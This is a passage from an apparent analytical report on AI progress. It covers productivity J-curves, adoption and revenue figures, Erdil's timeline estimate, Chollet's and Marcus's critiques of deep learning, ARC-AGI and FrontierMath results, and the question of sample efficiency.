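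Electrification also shows why productivity statistics can mislead in a technology's early years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm that produces $100 million of goods a year diverts $5 million worth of staff time to cleaning up its records and redesigning its work around AI. National accounts include that time as a cost but don't count the redesigned process as output, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. If output later rises to $110 million with the same staff, measured productivity rises by more than the firm's true gain, because the accounts leave out the earlier investment. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected American figures for this kind of investment in computers and software, productivity in 2017 was about 16 per cent higher than the official level.

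Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is useless. Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect rapid change also make this point, because even electricity took decades to produce measurable gains. However, people can cite the J-curve to excuse disappointing figures for a long time, and a technology that never raised productivity would produce much the same figures at first.

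### The argument for decades and the replies to it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they describe this as their median outcome without giving probabilities. They think the effects will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and they say in their guide that they don't expect capabilities to hit a wall. Narayanan still expected "decades, not months or years" in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

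Their argument therefore supports the pace premise but not the shortfall premise. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the future systems they describe seem to think almost as generally as humans and would be AGI, or close to it. If so, they are predicting slow adoption of near-general intelligence rather than decades of narrow AI.

Much of the evidence for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* comes from decisions with serious consequences. Passages quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describe a review of about 50 applications that predict people's future behaviour, such as tools for assessing criminal risk. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers. One reason for caution is that a tool can pass its developers' tests and then fail in use. A widely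 used program for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

The AI Futures Project, which published the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest adopters set the pace rather than the most cautious. Its members argue that people use chatbots at work without waiting for their hospital or law firm to approve them. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. They care most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. They expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to remove many of the remaining obstacles.

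Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mean little without details of what people use the tools for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. That is so far from 76 per cent that the two surveys must have had different questions or very different samples of doctors.

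The replies seem strongest on individual use. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can now try a new capability as soon as a company releases it, which removes one cause of delay. Their argument is stronger for institutions, since a doctor who consults a chatbot hasn't changed how the hospital schedules patients or who is liable for mistakes. They also argue that AI can't overcome these obstacles by improving its own technical design, though they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

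According to *Lab vs. Life*, the forecast also assumes that each round of AI progress has to wait for people to deploy the previous one widely. Narayanan's slides argue that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. That would tie the speed of invention to the speed of adoption. But *Lab vs. Life* also mentions the possibility that an AI that became extremely good at coding would pick up general skills and then need little feedback from the world to advance in other areas. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual effects wouldn't prove that AI resembles earlier technologies.

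### Driverless taxis

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of how adoption can slow invention. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers use to improve the software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours because it could play millions of games against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

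In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Google began its own project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By early 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Uber handles more than 30 million rides and deliveries a day, so Waymo's total was less than 0.2 per cent of Uber's. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* describes self-driving cars as still nowhere near ubiquitous.

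Like LeCun, the AI Futures Project compares self-driving cars with teenagers learning to drive, but it is more hopeful. It attributes the two decades to the amount of data current AI needs, and sees nothing to prevent a future system from learning as efficiently as a person.

That might solve the problem of learning to drive, but not that of proving that the car is safe. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents' worth of deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below 3/n. To show that it is safer than people on this measure, the fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take five years. Ten thousand cars would take six months, but few regulators would allow ten thousand before seeing the evidence. (Less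 serious crashes are more common, so a company can show an improvement in those much sooner.)

However, engineers spent part of those two decades waiting for better methods, because the 2004 race took place before the rise of deep learning. The case is good evidence that safety-critical uses take a long time to develop, but firms probably need less time to apply methods that already work.

### Radiology

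In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

By 2025 the FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. But American hospitals still wanted radiologists, and that year they offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Narayanan notes that the profession is forecast to grow for decades. He doesn't attribute this growth to any particular ability at which radiologists have been shown to beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

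Radiologists may still be employed partly because many approved devices look for one condition in one type of scan, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong, discuss it with other doctors and take responsibility for the report. Faster reading can also make scans cheaper and increase demand for them. Radiologists' continued employment is therefore weak evidence about how well AI reads images, but it is good evidence that AI can succeed at a task and leave the occupation largely intact. This is only one occupation, though, and people who expect rapid change can reply that a more general system would take over the rest of the job too.

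### How much people and firms use AI

Estimates of how quickly AI is spreading vary because some surveys ask whether people have used it and others ask whether it has changed their work. The broadest questions produce the highest figures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey in which 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who used personal computers three years after their introduction. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts American use at 62 per cent in May 2026.

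Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, citing among other evidence that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that ChatGPT apparently added only another 100 million users over the following year. Growth later picked up again, and in October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users.

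Figures for use at work are much lower. By late 2025, 21 per cent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. A PwC survey cited by Business Standard found that 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. An estimate from August 2024 put generative AI's share of American working hours at between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The objection is fair for a single decision, but hours do matter for measuring how much human labour AI has replaced.

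Firms are adopting AI steadily but not very quickly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, 80 per cent of firms would be using it by about 2036. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so the date could be earlier. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI for one minor task the same as one that has reorganised around it.

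Surveys do not yet show AI affecting profits at a growing share of firms. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, reported in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, 37 per cent said AI contributed to their company's operating profit, compared with 39 per cent in McKinsey's 2025 survey. In an earlier survey cited by The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that the spread of AI felt "surprisingly slow" given what was possible. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, called AI a rounding error in everyday life and thought the revolution could take a century.

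The laboratories' revenue suggests a much faster change. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion. In August Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. None of these figures comes from audited accounts, and annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates a growing company's revenue over the past year. Even so, customers are clearly paying far more for AI than they were two years ago. A small group of heavy users could account for much of that growth, which would explain why revenue has risen so quickly while most firms report little effect.

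### Erdil's revenue argument

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) uses revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do all the work people can do remotely. This threshold is close to this report's definition of general intelligence, but it also requires AI to be doing the work on a large scale.

Erdil begins with the total wages for jobs that people could do from home. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and these jobs account for 46 per cent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. He reduces this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind.

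He then asks how long AI revenue would take to reach that level. He uses Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly results and sells chips to laboratories, large technology companies and other buyers. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, around 2032 or 2033. If it kept adding about as many dollars each quarter as it had since early 2023, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries.

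Erdil considers the second estimate much too pessimistic, but he also expects growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He therefore assumes that the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by about 30 per cent with each doubling. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years, or around 2045, and he sees a 30 per cent chance that it will happen within ten years. He doubts that automated AI research will bring the date forward much.

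He supports the 20-year figure with a separate estimate of computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, $10 trillion a year would by then buy about ten times the computing power he estimates for all human brains. His estimate for brains depends on how much computation a brain performs, which nobody knows well.

Nvidia's later results allow a partial check. The table's figures come from NVIDIA (2025) and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), except for the last two columns, which are calculated from those figures.

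| Quarter ending | Revenue | Four times that | Doublings left to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $140 billion | 7.2 |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $228 billion | 6.5 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $385 billion | 5.7 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $463 billion | 5.4 |

Growth has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. Revenue rose by 62 per cent in the year to October 2025 and by 103 per cent in the year after that. If it kept growing at 103 per cent a year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, which is at the early end of the range Erdil calculated by assuming no slowdown.

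The date still depends heavily on his assumption about future growth. If the next doubling takes one year and the growth rate then falls by 30 per cent with each doubling, the next five doublings would take 1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.2 years, and the remaining 0.4 of a doubling would take about 2.5 more. Revenue would reach the threshold after about 14 years, around 2040. Two years of fast growth have made a late date less likely, but the slowdown may only have been postponed.

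Chip sales also measure what companies are willing to invest in AI, not what AI has earned by doing work. Much of that investment depends on borrowing. Arab News cites a Federal Reserve warning that debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, five times the 2023 total. Nvidia had disclosed $105 billion in possible liabilities connected with a data centre leased by OpenAI, so it is partly backing demand for its own products. The laboratories' revenue measures more directly what customers pay for AI. The unaudited figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion a year, still about seven doublings short of the threshold.

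The threshold could be too high or too low. Competition might push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces. If AI could do all remote work for a quarter of the present cost, its revenue might stop at $5 trillion, two doublings sooner. But narrow products can also earn a great deal, as the iPhone has, so revenue could pass the threshold without any system being generally intelligent.

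Revenue growth alone therefore can't distinguish a very lucrative set of narrow applications from steady progress towards AGI, because both would look roughly the same at today's level of revenue. A more useful sign would be which tasks customers stop paying people to do. If firms buy more AI every year but still employ people to supply the skills it lacks and connect one system's work to another's, the revenue, however large, is coming from narrow AI.

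## Limits in reasoning and handling the unfamiliar

Sceptics who think today's methods lack something that general intelligence needs usually point to the ways trained networks fail. Their oldest argument is that deep learning only recombines its training data, and therefore fails on anything new. If this is right, people will have to supply new examples for each new kind of work, and AI will stay narrow however far developers scale it up.

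### Chollet's theory of generalisation

François Chollet gives a systematic version of this argument in the closing chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. It has five steps:

1. Training fits a smooth curve to a large set of examples. The curve has billions of adjustable numbers, but the principle is the same as drawing a line through points on a graph.
2. Developers then freeze the curve, so the finished network can only retrieve and blend what it stored in training.
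3. Blending works for inputs close to the training examples and breaks down further away.
4. Smooth curves are bad at representing exact, step-by-step rules, so a network makes mistakes even in procedures that appeared many times in its training data.
5. General intelligence means coping with situations unlike any in the past, which requires building a new program on the spot from familiar pieces.

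If all five steps hold, a bigger curve won't be generally intelligent.

Chollet illustrates the third step with an image network that had no sofas in its training data and labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes a similar failure in AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players of the strategy game StarCraft II. At first it could play only on the maps it had trained on, although a human beginner can easily play on a new map.

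Addition illustrates the fourth step. The questions 4,998 + 1 and 4,999 + 1 are almost identical, but every digit changes between their answers, 4,999 and 5,000, which is hard for a smooth curve to reproduce. Chollet writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never perfect. He puts the accuracy of large language models at about 70 per cent when they can't run code.

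Nobody disputes the first step, since it describes how training works. A system that got better at a new kind of problem while working on it would be evidence against the second. Success on tasks unlike anything in the training data would be evidence against the third. A network that learned an exact rule and applied it without exception would be evidence against the fourth. The fifth is partly a definition, so evidence bears on it less directly.

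Chollet agrees that the second step no longer describes the best systems, because reasoning models do much of their work after training. Writing out intermediate steps also leaves the curve with simpler problems to fit. Adding two digits and a carry has only 200 possible cases (10 × 10 × 2), and a network can learn them all. A network that adds one column at a time can in principle add very long numbers without moving far from its training examples. Chollet's theory may therefore be right about a single pass through a network but explain little about a system that makes thousands of passes.

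### Marcus's list and the missing capacities

Marcus's 2018 paper lists ten concerns about deep learning. Six of them bear directly on reasoning and unfamiliar problems:

- Networks need far more examples than people do.
- They transfer little of what they learn to similar tasks.
- They have no natural way to represent nested structure, such as a clause within a clause.
- They are poor at drawing conclusions that a text doesn't state.
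- They make little use of prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
- They don't distinguish causes from correlations.

The other limits are that networks are opaque, rely on a stable world, give answers that people can't fully trust, and are difficult to build into larger systems. These are serious engineering problems, but a generally intelligent system could have some of them, since people are generally intelligent and also fairly opaque.

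Marcus traces many of these problems to one weakness, which he demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied new even numbers correctly but failed on all odd ones. Given 15, for instance, they returned 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the last digit of the output had been 0 in every example, and training had never linked it to the last digit of the input.

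A person would probably have guessed the rule "copy the number", but the examples fit the rule "copy every digit except the last, which is always 0" equally well. The experiment therefore shows that these networks lacked a human preference for the simpler rule, not that they couldn't have learned that rule from better evidence.

AI Impacts catalogues sceptical arguments by the capacity that current methods supposedly lack, without taking a position on which arguments are right. It notes that one can reply either that general intelligence doesn't need the capacity or that current methods can supply it. Three of the capacities are especially relevant here.

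The first limit concerns causal models. Height and vocabulary rise together in children because growing up causes both. Marcus argues that a network easily learns the correlation but not the cause. A system that entered an unfamiliar environment, learned what its actions did, and used that knowledge to reach a goal would be evidence against his claim.

Compositional structure allows someone who understands "walk twice" to learn the verb "jog" and then understand "jog twice". Marcus cites experiments from 2017 in which recurrent networks failed badly when a test required this skill. A network that succeeded would learn the parts and then handle combinations its developers had withheld from training.

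An abstract rule applies to every possible input, including those absent from training. A network that recovered a withheld part of a rule would therefore be evidence against the claim that networks learn only statistical patterns.

The catalogue also includes common sense, which has become harder to test. Marcus asked whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. His paper has been online since 2018, so both questions are probably now in models' training data.

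### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with the unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules depend only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

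ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its tasks combine several rules. People take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal.

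For years, results on ARC-AGI-1 supported Chollet's view. Language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but their scores rose only from 0 to about 10 per cent. But in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with much more computation. Chollet described this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. In March 2026, models without extended reasoning still did poorly.

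He was therefore right that bigger pretrained models would not be enough. But the shortfall premise is about all of today's deep-learning methods, including reinforcement learning and extended reasoning, and o3 was evidence against the sceptics on that question.

Leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Smaller systems scored much lower. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent under strict computing limits.

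ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a solver learns each game. For each completed level, the score is

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human tester used and a is the number the solver used. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a run stops when the solver has used five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least 4 per cent. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that barely completed the first level of every game and nothing else would therefore score about 0.27 per cent overall.

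When the test was released in March 2026, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, so models were barely getting past the introductory levels. ARC Prize later analysed 160 replays in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found failures much like those Chollet's theory predicts. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept acting on that misunderstanding.

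A few months later, on the same private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with the alternative, as mentioned earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that with the alternative software, a version of Astra using maximum reasoning took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong.

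Astra's notes also help explain its success. During play, it invented a compact, code-like notation to record objects, positions, rules and planned moves. This looks a lot like building a program for a new situation, which Chollet said curve fitting could not do. Marcus could reasonably reply that the notes are symbols, which he always said networks would need to manipulate, but the toolkit produced them without a separate symbolic system designed by people.

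### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows a game to a model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It carries forward notes the model selects, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The provider's harness for Astra preserves that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out much of each game again after every move, because the official harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

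OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize also found that the harness makes a large difference when it tested Astra itself. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the standard harness and 96.7 per cent in the provider's. Preserved reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since there should have been much less of it at that setting. A fuller record of the game probably helped too.

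The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. The 99.9 per cent figure seems more appropriate for judging what Astra can do, because a human player doesn't forget the reasoning behind each move and the memory features aren't specific to these games.

Harnesses that contain advice about particular games may not help with others. In one experiment, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

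Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web explained this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and acknowledged that its own coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so a perfect score is well above ordinary human performance.

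### Research mathematics

Progress was similarly fast on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. OpenAI reports 98 per cent. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

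The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after a review that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the improvement might therefore come from better questions, but errors can't explain most of the rise from 5 per cent. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent.

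Mathematics at this level is evidence against the view that networks can't carry out long chains of exact reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar situations, because a model can draw on a huge mathematical literature.

### A rule that interpolation can't supply

It is hard to tell whether a large model's success involved anything new, because few outsiders know what was in its training data. Gray (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* by training very small transformers on artificial data.

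The main experiment used a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A cell's next value depended on its current value and those of its two neighbours. If an odd number of the three were 1, the cell became 1, and otherwise it became 0. Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray withheld the answer for one pattern by leaving it out of the training loss wherever that pattern occurred.

Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, for which the correct answer is 1. The three most similar patterns (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Three others differ from it in two places and give 1, while 000 differs in all three and gives 0. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights that a method gives to patterns one, two and three changes away, the evidence for the correct answer minus the evidence against it is

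3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can't be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones, so blending the answers of similar examples can't produce the right result.

The transformer had another source of information about the withheld pattern because it had to predict four successive rows. A wrong value for that pattern caused mistakes in later cells that did count towards the loss, and gradient descent could use those mistakes to correct the value. In short training runs, only 8 of 80 attempts succeeded. With more than four times as much training, 47 of 60 attempts succeeded on patterns that had failed at first. Gray examined two fully successful networks and found that they had learned the exact rule.

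In a further test with a more complicated rule, success depended on the training method. All ten networks succeeded when Gray trained them by passing their predicted probabilities from one step to the next. Only one in ten succeeded when he first rounded the predictions to 0 or 1, and none did when he trained them to predict a single step.

Gray also trained networks to identify the two operations that had produced a number and then apply them to another number. Each network was trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On four withheld pairs that he studied in detail, average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 per cent, while the simplest similarity method scored zero. This is some evidence that networks can combine known parts in new ways, though they often failed.

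These experiments contradict the claim that a transformer can never go beyond interpolation. Gray acknowledges that they don't show how often large language models do so. Ordinary text is much messier than rows of zeros and ones, and it may not contain enough indirect evidence for a model to correct a wrong rule.

The experiments also don't address most of Chollet's argument. Gray's networks learned the hidden answer during training, whereas Chollet is mainly concerned with what a network can do after its weights are frozen. A defender of interpolation could argue that training created an internal space in which similar examples had the right answers. Gray replies that creating such a space already requires computing the rule. This seems right, and it means that "interpolation" limits networks much less than it sounds.

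In Marcus's 1997 experiment, none of the training examples depended on the last digit of an odd number, so the network received no signal about it. Gray's data, by contrast, contained the consequences of the missing answer. Networks may be able to learn rules they are never shown directly, as long as getting the rule wrong causes errors somewhere else.

### How sceptics can answer the scores

Developers may have trained their models for the tests. For ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times if necessary. The private puzzles then no longer look unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened, intentionally or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbers for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither this colour code nor the test's name.

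Chollet generalizes this objection with what he calls the shortcut rule. He argues that researchers who aim at one measure of success tend to achieve it and little else. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without bringing general intelligence much closer.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Its 55 semi-private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code needed for separate solutions. But a company could still train a model on thousands of games it made itself, and outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI did something like this with Astra.

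Models have also beaten each new test sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. This may be because models are getting better at generalising or because companies are getting better at targeting the tests. New games from unfamiliar designers, made after a model's training has finished and used only once, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

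Sceptics can also object to the amount of computation used, though this objection is now much weaker for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 cost more than $20,000 per puzzle to reach 88 per cent on that test. Chollet compares this to cracking a code with a supercomputer, and argues that someone who has to try every possible solution isn't being intelligent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that the later Google model scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle, nearly 40,000 times cheaper.

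Astra is still expensive to run on ARC-AGI-3. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while human testers received roughly $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed. The scores don't reflect this difference in cost because the scoring rule penalises wasted moves but not wasted computation. High costs can keep a system out of ordinary use for a while, but given the price history of ARC-AGI-1, they are a poor basis for predicting a barrier that will last decades.

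A more durable objection is that a computer can check the answers to these tests. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on their answers. The foundation thinks this dependence on knowledge distinguishes the models from people, who can reason about a field they know little about. Astra's success in games designed to require almost no prior knowledge counts against the part of the claim about knowledge.

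It doesn't remove the need for feedback. The games are closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect, and completing a level confirms that the player did something right. Mathematics has proofs and final answers that can be checked. But a manager deciding whether to enter a new market may never find out whether another decision would have been better. When models designed evaluations for METR, the evaluations were poor, which fits this objection.

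Sceptics can also point to ordinary work, where even the best agent failed most of the long professional tasks in GDPx. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Astra's puzzle scores show reasoning is solved. But unfamiliarity is only one possible cause of the failures. An agent may also fail because the instructions are unclear, a safety filter stops it, or a small early mistake ruins the rest of the task.

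Some older evidence of brittleness is now weak. Chollet describes a riddle about a girl named Alice that language models could solve with the usual numbers but not with altered ones, and says developers patched many such failures one at a time. Marcus reports a 2017 study in which irrelevant sentences cut the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75 to 36 per cent. These failures were real, but they don't show how often Astra makes similar mistakes.

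### Which barriers remain

| Predicted barrier | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers can only interpolate | Fallen | A small transformer learned a rule that interpolation gets wrong |
| Networks can't combine known parts in new ways | Fallen as an absolute claim | Gray's networks sometimes handled withheld combinations |
| Today's methods can't solve unfamiliar grid puzzles | Fallen | Scores above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, though targeted training may have helped |
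| AI can't work out causes and effects in a new environment | Fallen for small, closed worlds | Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Larger pretrained models won't be enough without extended reasoning | Standing | Such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 |
| AI can't reliably do work whose quality is hard to check | Standing | The big gains are on tests with exact answers |
| People can't fully trust a network's answers | Standing | Agents still fail most long professional tasks |
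| Networks have no "natural way" to represent nested structure | Untestable as stated | Nobody has specified what would count as natural |
| Networks don't really understand | Untestable as stated | Any success can be put down to imitation |
| Networks fail on anything sufficiently new | Untestable as stated | There is no agreed measure of newness |

The remaining barriers give less support than the original argument did to the premise that today's methods will fall short of general intelligence. These methods already include extended reasoning, so the weakness of models without it no longer matters much. Unreliability and the need for checkable answers could keep AI narrow, but neither follows directly from the claim that networks fit curves. Better feedback or better ways to catch mistakes might reduce both problems without replacing today's methods.

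Chollet's own idea of novelty also makes the strongest version of the argument hard to defend. He compares the world to a kaleidoscope, in which a few pieces produce endless patterns, and thinks people handle new situations by recombining abstractions from old ones. If he is right, recombining past experience isn't a defect in itself. The important questions are how different a new situation the system can handle, and how much data and computation it needs to do so. ARC-AGI measures this for small puzzles and games, but the ARC Prize Foundation is still working out how to measure it for open-ended innovation.

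## Limits in learning from experience

The other main argument that today's methods will fall short of general intelligence is that they can't produce a system that learns on the job as people do. A new employee usually becomes useful within a few months, after some mistakes and some advice from colleagues. Deep networks need far more examples than a person does, and their developers normally stop them from learning once they are released.

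### How much experience people and networks need

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or hour of experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, with Waymo's system, which has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage is about 130,000 times the teenager's.

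That ratio exaggerates the gap. Waymo drove many of those miles to carry passengers, and its engineers might have needed far fewer. Its cars also have to be safer than a newly qualified teenager. But even if 99 per cent of the miles were unnecessary, the system would still have needed more than a thousand times as much practice as a teenager.

The gap in language is about as large. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to a common estimate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 11 trillion English words, which is about 110,000 times as many as the child hears.

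Language models can do things a 13-year-old can't, such as draft a contract in four languages. In the BabyLM contest, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers reported that the best entries in 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words. The contest's tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, so much of the extra text may go towards breadth of knowledge.

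LeCun adds that children also learn by looking. By his estimates, which have varied, a four-year-old has taken in at least as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. But children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be the whole explanation.

### What evolution supplied

Dario Amodei gave Patel another reply in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses, while a language model starts with random weights, so Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and what one person learns in a lifetime. If he is right, comparing a model's training data with a single childhood is misleading, because training also has to produce some of what a child inherits through evolution.

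However, evolution can't have supplied many facts. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying up to 2 bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up more than 2,500 times as much space. The genome could still encode a very good way of learning, which might not need much space.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks evolution explains only some of the gap. He told Patel in November 2025 that it has probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. At five, he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home. But our distant ancestors didn't need mathematics or programming, so Sutskever takes people's ability to learn these reliably as a sign that they have a better general method of learning. He also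 says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make that method harder to copy.

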